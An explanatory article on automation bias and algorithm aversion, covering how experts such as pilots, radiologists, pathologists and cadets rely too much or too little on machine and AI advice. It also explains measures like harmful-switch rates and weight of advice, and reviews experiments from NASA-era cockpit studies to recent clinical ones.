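# Automation bias among doctors, pilots and judges, and the design of expert forecasting with machines

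## Machine advice, expert judgement and automation bias

People show automation bias when they rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information themselves, and make errors as a result. Psychologists working with NASA named it in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits, and later researchers looked for it among doctors, judges and professional forecasters. In each of these settings, a computer gives advice and a qualified person remains responsible for the decision. Sometimes the person follows wrong advice or rejects correct advice.

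A decision aid is any automated system that gives an expert a prediction, a recommendation or a warning. The standard example from the cockpit is the flight management computer. According to *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), such a computer can fly the aircraft, work out a route that saves fuel, find faults and their causes, and either advise the crew what to do or do it automatically. A radiologist who reads mammograms may use a program that circles suspicious areas. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may receive a risk score, which a formula computes from facts such as age, criminal record and missed hearings. A meteorologist begins the shift with the output of a weather model, such as a 70% chance of thunderstorms over an airport that afternoon. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is also a decision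 aid when a doctor asks it for a diagnosis.

### Expert decisions as forecasts

Like the meteorologist, the other three experts make forecasts. The pilot has to predict whether a storm will close the route before the aircraft gets there, and the judge has to predict whether the defendant will return to court. The radiologist has to decide whether a shadow is cancer, which is a question about the present, but researchers can score the answer in the same way as a prediction because only a biopsy or the following years will settle it. A machine forecast is a decision aid's estimate of what is or will be true, often expressed as a probability.

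The forecast is only part of the decision. A judge may accept that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing the hearing and still have to decide whether that risk justifies jail. An expert who overrides a decision aid, departing from its recommendation, can therefore have reasons unrelated to the accuracy of the forecast.

The value of a warning depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the event occurs. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 women at a screening clinic have cancer, and that a program marks 90% of the women with cancer and 10% of those without it. The program marks 9 women with cancer and 99 without, so only 9 of the 108 marked women, or about 8%, have cancer. A radiologist who remembers the 90% but forgets the base rate will take each mark far too seriously. After hundreds of false marks, the same radiologist may start to disregard the marks entirely.

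Researchers often use the Brier score to compare probability forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on a day that turns out wet, and 30% on a day that stays dry, scores ((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) / 2 = 0.065. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. A low score can mislead when events are rare. If an event occurs in 1% of cases, a forecaster who answers 1% every time scores about 0.01, which looks excellent even though the forecasts do not distinguish one case from another. Brier scores for an expert and a machine are therefore comparable only if both forecast the same cases.

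Formulas have long outperformed unaided people at such tasks. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) recounts that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in 1954, on subjects including academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas outperformed the human forecasters. A pooled analysis from 2000 of 136 studies of human health and behaviour found that formulas outperformed people by 10% on average. These studies compared people alone with formulas alone, so they do not show how well a person decides after seeing a formula's output. An organisation that buys a decision aid cannot assume complementarity, in which expert and machine together do better than either alone.

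### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

An omission error occurs when someone misses something because the decision aid did not point it out. For example, a radiologist might spend less time than usual on a mammogram because the program marked nothing on it, and miss a small tumour they would have found without the program.

An expert makes a commission error by following a decision aid's wrong advice even though available evidence contradicts it. For example, a program circles a patch of tissue, and the radiologist orders a biopsy even though the previous years' images, open on the next screen, show the same patch unchanged and harmless. If the expert had no way of discovering that the advice was wrong, following it was bad luck rather than a commission error.

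Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it has worked well so far. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the case of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Complacency and automation bias overlap, and writers often use the terms interchangeably, but complacency describes how a person monitors a system, while automation bias describes a faulty decision. A crew can be complacent for years without harm if the equipment keeps working. A doctor who carefully examines all the evidence is not complacent, but can still make a commission error by giving the program's output too much weight. The two occurred together on the *Royal Majesty*, where poor monitoring led to an omission error when the crew missed a fault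 that no alarm had signalled.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when one would take the same advice from a person, or when one knows the machine is more accurate. In an example from Dietvorst and colleagues, a driver leaves the usual route to work on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late. The driver will probably shrug off the mistake, but if the car's GPS had made it, many drivers would be reluctant to use the GPS again.

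Their experiments tested this idea with money at stake. In the first, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers and predicted, from real application files, how well past students had done. Before the paid round, some participants watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would determine their bonus, which was one dollar for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth. Across the five studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The laboratory participants were mostly in their early twenties and had no experience of admissions. But professional knowledge may not help. In a 1986 experiment cited in the paper,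 people with more expertise in the subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result.

The general terms are over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance is following wrong advice when one's own judgement was, or would have been, right. For example, a physician correctly reads a heart tracing as normal, then changes the diagnosis because the machine's printout reads "atrial fibrillation". Under-reliance is rejecting right advice when one's own judgement was, or would have been, wrong. Lee and See mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. The older terms misuse and disuse mean nearly the same things. Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse in 1997 as over-reliance that can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions.

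A physician who repeats an error in the printout has not over-relied on it if they would have misread the tracing anyway. To identify over-reliance, an experimenter has to know what the physician would have concluded unaided. Over-reliance is harder to identify when the advice is a probability. If a model gives a 10% chance of fog and fog closes the airport, the forecast may still have been good, because fog should follow one such forecast in ten. Only a long run of cases will show whether the meteorologist was right to accept it.

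The same expert can rely on a machine too much on some days and too little on others. A general instruction to trust the machine less would lead experts to follow less of its advice, both wrong and right, and could easily increase their errors.

### Origins of the research

The worry that automation might make the human part of a job harder is older than the phrase "automation bias". *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It begins with designers who consider the human operator unreliable and try to eliminate the operator from the system. They automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support for any of them. In practice, the operator still has to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it is not.

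Taking over an automated process requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automated process may now be a beginner again. This matters most at takeover, because something has usually gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. The operator also lacks current knowledge of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called in suddenly by an alarm has no time to do this. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation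 would not have.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Managers sometimes required operators to keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's deeper objection is that if a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, a human has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need an operator to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

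Most of this concerns machines that act, whereas a decision aid only advises. Bainbridge had doubts about computer advice too. Operators who follow a computer's instructions get no practice in thinking about the process, and they react more slowly than those who work out the sequence of actions themselves. She also cited a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

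In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center and later San Francisco State University, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested such concerns in experiments on decision aids. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on four years of the work, explains the distinction between omission and commission errors and describes five studies. The first needed a comparison group without an aid, because people also miss things without machines. It gave 80 students a simulated flight task, and those with an automated monitoring aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than those without one.

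Other studies in the programme tested whether a second crew member would help and examined why commission errors happen. Skitka considered two explanations. People may act on the machine's advice without looking for other information, or they may see that information and discount it. A designer could move the contrary evidence to the middle of the screen, which might help people who never looked for it but would do little for people who saw it and preferred the machine's answer.

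Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, brought together the research on complacency and automation bias and explained both as products of attention. In their model, a reliable system and a favourable attitude to automation make a person ready to rely on the system. When other tasks compete for attention, that person does less to check the system against the underlying information. Because the system usually works, this rarely causes harm, and the person becomes even less likely to check next time. When the system does fail, the lack of checking leads to an omission or commission error. If the person notices the failure, their trust drops and recovers slowly.

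A person can also look at the right instrument without taking in the reading, so evidence that they looked does not prove that they were paying attention. The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice did not remove them. If the model is right, warning staff to stay alert has limited value, because it does not change their other duties or the system's long record of success. It is harder to say how much monitoring would be enough. Checking an instrument less often because it rarely fails is sensible up to a point, so judging someone complacent requires some standard of how often a well-informed person with the same workload would have looked.

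### Automation bias with current AI

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists automation bias among the risks to human autonomy. The report reviews research published before December 2025, and more than 100 experts advised on it. Its executive summary defines automation bias as "the tendency to trust AI system outputs without sufficient scrutiny". The chapter defines it more narrowly, as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The first definition is close to complacency, and the second is close to commission errors. The chapter mentions omission errors when it refers to older research on aviation and monitoring tasks.

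The chapter's main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. The finding about effort is more useful to interface designers, who can change how many steps a correction takes. However, annotation is very different from flying a plane or deciding a court case, and Bengio and colleagues note that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

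They also report a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was "approximately 6% lower" after several months of working with it. This is evidence of lost skill, which Bainbridge predicted for plant operators, rather than of automation bias, since the clinicians had no machine advice when their detection fell. The two problems can still make each other worse. A doctor who has become less able to find tumours unaided is also less able to notice when the program misses one.

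The remedies that Bengio and colleagues collect include helping users form accurate expectations of a system early on, prompting them to think slowly before accepting a suggestion, and running "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests its employees for over-reliance. They add that such measures have a drawback, because people often hand work to an AI system for convenience, and a rule that makes them do the work without it takes away some of that benefit.

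## Measuring whether experts rely on a machine too much or too little

Over-reliance and under-reliance both depend on what the expert would have decided without the aid, so the usual test records two judgements for each case. The expert studies the case and gives an answer, sees the aid's advice, and then gives a final answer. The experimenter knows the correct answer to every case and how accurate the advice is. Psychologists first used this arrangement to study how people take advice from each other. They call it a judge-advisor system, where the "judge" is whoever makes the decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI, and 20 of them recorded a first judgement.

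An accurate aid rarely gives wrong advice for researchers to study. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, an expert has to work through 500 cases to see about ten errors. Researchers therefore insert wrong advice on purpose, known as seeded errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which did not exist. A hospital can run a similar test on old cases with known results, so that the seeded errors harm nobody.

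### Harmful and beneficial switches

A switch is a change from one's own first answer to the aid's answer. It is harmful if the first answer was right and the advice wrong, and beneficial if the first answer was wrong and the advice right. This gives two rates:

Harmful-switch rate = harmful switches ÷ cases in which the expert was right at first and the advice was wrong

Beneficial-switch rate = beneficial switches ÷ cases in which the expert was wrong at first and the advice was right

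Ideally the harmful-switch rate would be 0% and the beneficial-switch rate 100%. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed equivalent measures. Their "relative AI reliance" is the beneficial-switch rate, and their "relative self-reliance" is 100% minus the harmful-switch rate. Both measures leave out cases where the expert and the aid agreed from the start, because nobody can tell then whether the expert relied on the aid.

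Suppose that an expert judges 200 yes-or-no cases. Alone, the expert is right in 150 of them, and the aid is right in 170. After seeing the advice, the expert gives these final answers:

| Expert's first answer | Aid's advice | Expert's final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 130 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (beneficial switch) | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (under-reliance) | 16 |
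| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (over-reliance) | 8 |

The aid was right in 40 cases where the expert was wrong, and the expert switched in 24 of them, a beneficial-switch rate of 60%. The aid was wrong in 20 cases where the expert was right, and the expert switched in 8 of them, a harmful-switch rate of 40%. The final score is 150 + 24 − 8 = 166. This is better than the expert alone (150) but worse than the aid alone (170), so the pair was not complementary. The expert got 8 cases wrong through over-reliance and 16 through under-reliance. Without either, the score would have been 190.

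Such rates are imprecise when they are based on few cases. The harmful-switch rate of 40% comes from only 20 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 61%.

Many researchers instead count over-reliance whenever a person's final answer matches wrong advice, whatever the person thought at first. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view, and 10 of their 22 studies used it. In the example, it adds the 10 cases in which the expert and the aid were both wrong initially. Over-reliance then appears in 18 of the 30 cases with wrong advice, or 60%, and under-reliance in 16 of the 170 cases with right advice, or about 9%. A manager who saw only those two percentages would probably try to make the expert more sceptical, even though the expert got 16 cases wrong by rejecting right advice and only 8 by switching to wrong advice.

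A single overall score can also mislead. If the expert in the example accepted all the advice, the score would rise from 166 to 170, but the harmful-switch rate would rise to 100%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar experimental result. Explanations alongside AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations affected participants' willingness to follow the advice about equally whether it was right or wrong, so there was no sign that they had become better at telling the difference.

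In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, some participants saw the AI's answer only when it contradicted their own. They switched to the AI's answer in about 16% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, and in about 59% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. The invented expert's beneficial-switch rate is almost the same as theirs, but the harmful-switch rate is much higher.

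### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, such as a probability or a percentage of tumour cells, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a meteorologist first gives a 40% chance of fog, sees a model's forecast of 80%, and settles on 50%, the weight of advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the meteorologist ignored the model, a weight of 1 means they adopted its forecast, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

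The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can take extreme values when the two are close. A meteorologist who starts at 40%, sees advice of 41% and ends at 45% has a weight of 5. Researchers often lower values above 1 to 1 and raise negative values to 0. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues warn in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) that this can mask how strongly people responded.

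Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, although moving halfway would generally have been more rational. Halfway is the right distance when the two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, because averaging them partly cancels the errors and makes the typical error about 29% smaller than that of either estimate. If the aid is much more accurate than the expert, the expert should move further. The weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance a person moves towards the advice, therefore cannot show over-reliance without information about how good the advice was.

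### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Switch rates are based on how each decision turned out, but even an expert who uses the evidence as well as possible will sometimes follow wrong advice.

Suppose that an expert is 30% sure that the answer is "yes". The aid gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the truth is "yes" or "no", and in this case its answer is "yes". In 100 cases like this, the true answer is "yes" in 30, and the aid gives "yes" in 27 of those. The true answer is "no" in the other 70, and the aid wrongly gives "yes" in 7 of those. The aid therefore gives "yes" 34 times and is right 27 times. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, expresses the same calculation:

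P(yes, given the aid's "yes") = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.79

The expert should move from 30% to about 79%, and so change the answer from "no" to "yes". In 7 of the 34 cases this will be a mistake, and a researcher who counts harmful switches will record 7 instances of over-reliance even though the expert reasoned perfectly. An expert who was only 5% sure of "yes" should move to about 32% and keep the answer "no". With this aid, an expert should switch only if they started out more than 10% sure of "yes". A test that records only yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish these two experts, so it is better to ask for a probability before and after the advice.

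The calculation assumes that the expert's and the aid's errors are independent, meaning that the aid is no more likely to fail on the cases that mislead the expert. An expert and an aid reading the same blurred image will often make the same mistake, so the aid's agreement or disagreement deserves less weight in such cases. The calculation also assumes that about 30% of the cases to which the expert assigns a 30% probability turn out to be "yes".

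The aid's accuracy may also differ between "yes" and "no" cases. If it wrongly gave "yes" in 40% of the cases where the truth was "no", its "yes" should move the expert's estimate only to 49%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) tested an aid with this kind of imbalance. In an online study, 46 people decided whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from an AI system. One version of the system was trained on data with far too many dengue cases. Participants were worse at judging when to rely on that version than on one trained on balanced data.

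Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, developed a fuller benchmark. They calculate the score a perfectly rational person would achieve by using all the available information to choose, in each case, between the human's first answer and the AI's. They then divide the gap between that score and people's actual scores into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

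In the 200-case example, the expert and the aid disagreed 60 times. If the case files contained enough information to settle every disagreement, a perfect expert would have switched 40 times and scored 190. The actual expert switched 32 times. If all 32 switches had helped, the score would have been 182. So of the 24 cases lost relative to the perfect score, 8 were lost by switching too rarely and 16 by switching in the wrong cases.

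If nothing in the files helped settle the disagreements, the best policy would be to follow the aid every time and score 170. Schemmer and colleagues likewise say that when nobody can detect the errors, people should always follow whichever performs better on average, the person or the aid. The expert in the example could detect some errors, because switching at random in 32 of the 60 disagreements would have scored only about 161.

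Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and suspected that explanations had made participants rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions did. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore hardly have helped. In another experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even a perfectly rational person would have gained almost nothing from the human answers, so the experiment was a poor test of complementarity.

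### Pathologists with and without a time limit

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI system's estimates on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers did not add any errors to its estimates.

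The percentage matters because some genetic tests are unreliable on samples with too little tumour DNA. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value.

An aid can make experts' estimates more accurate on average and still change more decisions for the worse than for the better. With the AI, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert crossed the 25% threshold to side with the AI, and 38 of these switches were harmful while 29 were beneficial.

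The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of the 560 consultations. Rosbach and colleagues call this the automation bias rate, and note that an earlier review found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields. The automation bias rate is much lower than a harmful-switch rate would be, because it is a share of all consultations, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The invented expert accepted wrong advice in 8 of 20 opportunities (40%), but in only 4% of all consultations.

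Time pressure did not change how often harmful switches happened, with 19 among the 280 estimates in each condition. After a harmful switch, the final estimate was wrong by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but this difference is uncertain because each group had 19 widely varying cases. The evidence that people moved further towards the AI under time pressure is stronger, because it comes from nearly all the estimates. On a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced participants moved less.

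The two-week gap made it harder for participants to remember their first answers, but it also makes their switches harder to interpret. Estimating tumour cells by eye is difficult, and an expert may give a different answer on another day without any advice, which may explain some of the 38 harmful switches and some of the 29 beneficial ones. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how many.

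### Cadets, the public and the source of the advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, examined whether it matters that advice comes from a machine. In 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger, who had attended university and had taken the same test in 2022.

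Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. In some trials they received no advice. In the others, they then received advice and could change their answer. The survey described the source of the advice as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

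Labeling the advice "human" or "AI" made little difference to how often people switched. Members of the public switched in 12.1% of trials with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice, while cadets switched in 6.5% and 6.1%, respectively. Cadets switched more often when the source was well tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was not (4.6%), but the public switched about equally often in both cases.

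Kahn and colleagues looked separately at the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could have checked the answer themselves. Cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. As in the pathology study, these are percentages of all such trials, including those in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex, attitudes to AI and performance in practice rounds.

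The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but the comparison cannot show it. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and the surveys took place three years apart. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice trials right, while the public got 52%, about the rate expected from guessing. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove the effect of this difference.

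The paper also reports that participants in both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier AI trials, and calls this algorithm aversion. The figure is almost certainly too high. Only about half of the trials contained correct advice, so a figure of 45% would mean that people rejected correct advice nine times out of ten. The count seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

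### Misleading results

The decision aids used in experiments often make far more errors than an organisation would accept in practice. An aid's effect on overall accuracy depends on its error rate, so researchers should report results for right and wrong advice separately. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the accuracy of people reading X-rays rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. The average gain would therefore be 4.3 points with an AI that was wrong half the time and 11.6 points with one that was wrong in a tenth of cases.

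This recalculation assumes that people respond to the advice the same way whatever its error rate, which is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Participants who see an error in every third case may become suspicious, and the experiment would then underestimate how often they would follow a rare error at work.

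Many studies also lack a comparison with human advice. People sometimes abandon a right answer because a colleague disagrees. If doctors followed the same wrong advice equally often from an AI and from a colleague, the problem would be how they take advice in general, and training about AI might not solve it. Researchers therefore need this comparison to attribute errors to automation, though a hospital can do without it if it only wants to know whether a particular program causes errors.

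In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about relying on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the scores accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. Some organisations may still prefer a trust questionnaire because it is cheaper than a test.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, found a similar gap among 68 health workers, 59 of them nurses. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of invented patients, with a diagnosis and a recommendation from an AI. They accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7, in a score that included a question about how likely they were to act on it. On average, they rated wrong recommendations about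 0.8 points lower than right ones. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about 16% of the right ones (112 of 680). These figures count 50 missing answers as rejections. Without them, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the right ones.

Choudhury and colleagues' result is a good reason not to treat low trust scores as a safeguard, but it does not show that half of the wrong advice led to over-reliance. They did not record participants' diagnoses before showing the AI's advice, so some participants may have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone. Most were nurses, and the study was not designed to test their ability to diagnose. Participants also had unusually strong reasons to doubt the AI, because only 10 of its 21 recommendations were right and they learned after each case whether it had been correct.

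The choice of participants limits much of this research. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers, often doing tasks unrelated to anything they knew. They may follow wrong advice because they cannot evaluate it, whereas a specialist might notice the error, or might reject good advice because they trust their own judgement.

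Recording a first judgement can change the result. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers were less easily misled when they had to form their own view first. A two-judgement test may therefore underestimate over-reliance in a workplace where the advice is on the screen from the start. To check for this, researchers can randomly assign experts to see the advice immediately or to work without it, then compare the groups' accuracy on the same cases. This comparison shows the aid's average effect but not which individual decisions it changed. It can also detect omission errors, which the two-judgement test usually misses because the expert has already searched the case before seeing that the aid flagged nothing.

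## What pilots do when the automation is wrong

The participants in all five studies that Skitka reported to NASA were university students, not pilots. In the first study, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. If three gauges turned red together, the correct response was to press a separate reset button. If a student didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after 10 seconds. The eight flights contained 100 such events.

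Half of the students had a monitoring aid, which announced events on the screen and recommended a response. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong recommendation for another six. These students knew the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Anyone who looked at the gauges or the map could therefore tell what to do.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. Skitka counted an omission error only if a student made no response, because even a wrong response showed that the student had noticed something. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations. Only one student followed none of the six, and 46% followed five or six.

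Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The reported averages imply this breakdown:

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong recommendation | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

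With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. The aid failed in 12 of 100 events. If it had failed in about 20 and students had reacted in the same way, the net benefit would have disappeared. This calculation treats all events as equally important, but in a real cockpit one missed engine fault could easily outweigh a hundred prompt responses to routine events.

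The students followed the aid even though they underestimated it. On average they thought that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its recommendations were right, when both figures were 94%. Those who agreed after the flights that the aid had let them hand over responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66), though some may have been describing what they had just done. The aid did not seem to make the work easier. The two groups found the task equally difficult and did not differ significantly in how well they kept the circle on the target.

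### A second person, an order to verify and training

In the second study, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the screen while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong recommendations.

Skitka also varied the training. Some participants learned that they could check the aid against the gauges and the map, and others learned that they must check it every time. A third group also had to check every time, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them. Half of all participants saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every recommendation.

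Participants who learned only that they could check the aid made an average of 3.84 commission errors out of six. Those who were ordered to check it made 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. Those who had also learned about the two types of error made 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Neither the second person nor the "Verify" prompt had a significant effect on errors of either kind. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and nothing in the experiment reduced them significantly.

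Telling people to verify recommendations doesn't help when the aid fails to announce an event, because there is no recommendation to check. They have to watch the gauges unprompted for the whole flight. The third group had received this advice and still missed about as many unannounced events as everyone else. The training did reduce commission errors by about a third, but participants who received it still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations. They also flew immediately after the lesson, so the study didn't test whether the benefit would last.

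*Automation bias and errors: Are crews better than individuals?* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) reports these results. The experiment tested a rather weak kind of crew, because the second student was busy with arithmetic and had no practice working with the first, whereas airline pilots train to check each other's actions. With only 48 pairs and 48 people flying alone, it could also have missed a modest benefit from having a second person.

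### Whether people look at the other evidence

In the last three studies, Skitka tested whether people who make commission errors overlook the other evidence or discount it. Students read about an emergency in which a computer and the gauges disagreed, so they did not have to look for the conflicting evidence. They learned how often each source was correct and chose which to follow.

The first emergency came from an earlier flight-simulator experiment. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) studied a proposed remedy for the checklist misuse that accident investigators had cited in several recent crashes. An electronic checklist can keep track of items that the crew has skipped, but Mosier and colleagues warned that it might also create new problems. In their simulation, the crew had to decide which of two engines was more badly damaged and shut it down. The automated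 monitoring pointed to one engine and the traditional instruments to the other.

In the written version, the pilot of a twin-engine aircraft hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Seventy students each made 18 choices. The stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied from choice to choice, as did the distance to the nearest airport. In one case, the computer was right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%, and the airport was far away.

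Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students had no overall preference for the computer. They usually followed whichever source was more reliable, and showed no clear preference when the two were equally reliable. The average was −0.01 among 69 students given a story about a car engine, and 0.04 among 61 given one about a nuclear reactor. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they act before looking at other evidence, not because they see that evidence and discount it.

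The three studies are good evidence against a general preference for computers, but weaker evidence about what happened in the flight task. The students were reading a story, so they had no joystick to handle and no experience of an aid that had just been right dozens of times. They were also told the exact reliability of each source, which people rarely know at work. The averages also hide differences between people. In the airplane study, scores clustered around two values, with one group following the computer in about two-thirds of its choices and another following the gauges about as often.

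Students in the car and reactor studies also tended to act when one source indicated a problem and the other did not. In the reactor story, they followed the computer in about 68% of their choices when it recommended a shutdown, and followed the gauges in about 69% when only the gauges indicated a problem. They were especially willing to shut down the reactor when a mistake could release radioactivity. In the car story, they preferred to stop only if the neighbourhood was safe.

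This complicates the results of the flight task, where the aid's wrong recommendations were always to act, while the gauges often showed that no action was needed. Some students may have followed the aid because pressing a button felt safer than doing nothing. To separate this explanation from automation bias, an experimenter would need an aid that sometimes wrongly advises people to do nothing.

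### Professional pilots and a false engine fire

In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published an experiment with professional pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The simulated flights included a false warning of an engine fire. No other indicator in the cockpit supported the warning, but every pilot shut down the engine, which was working normally.

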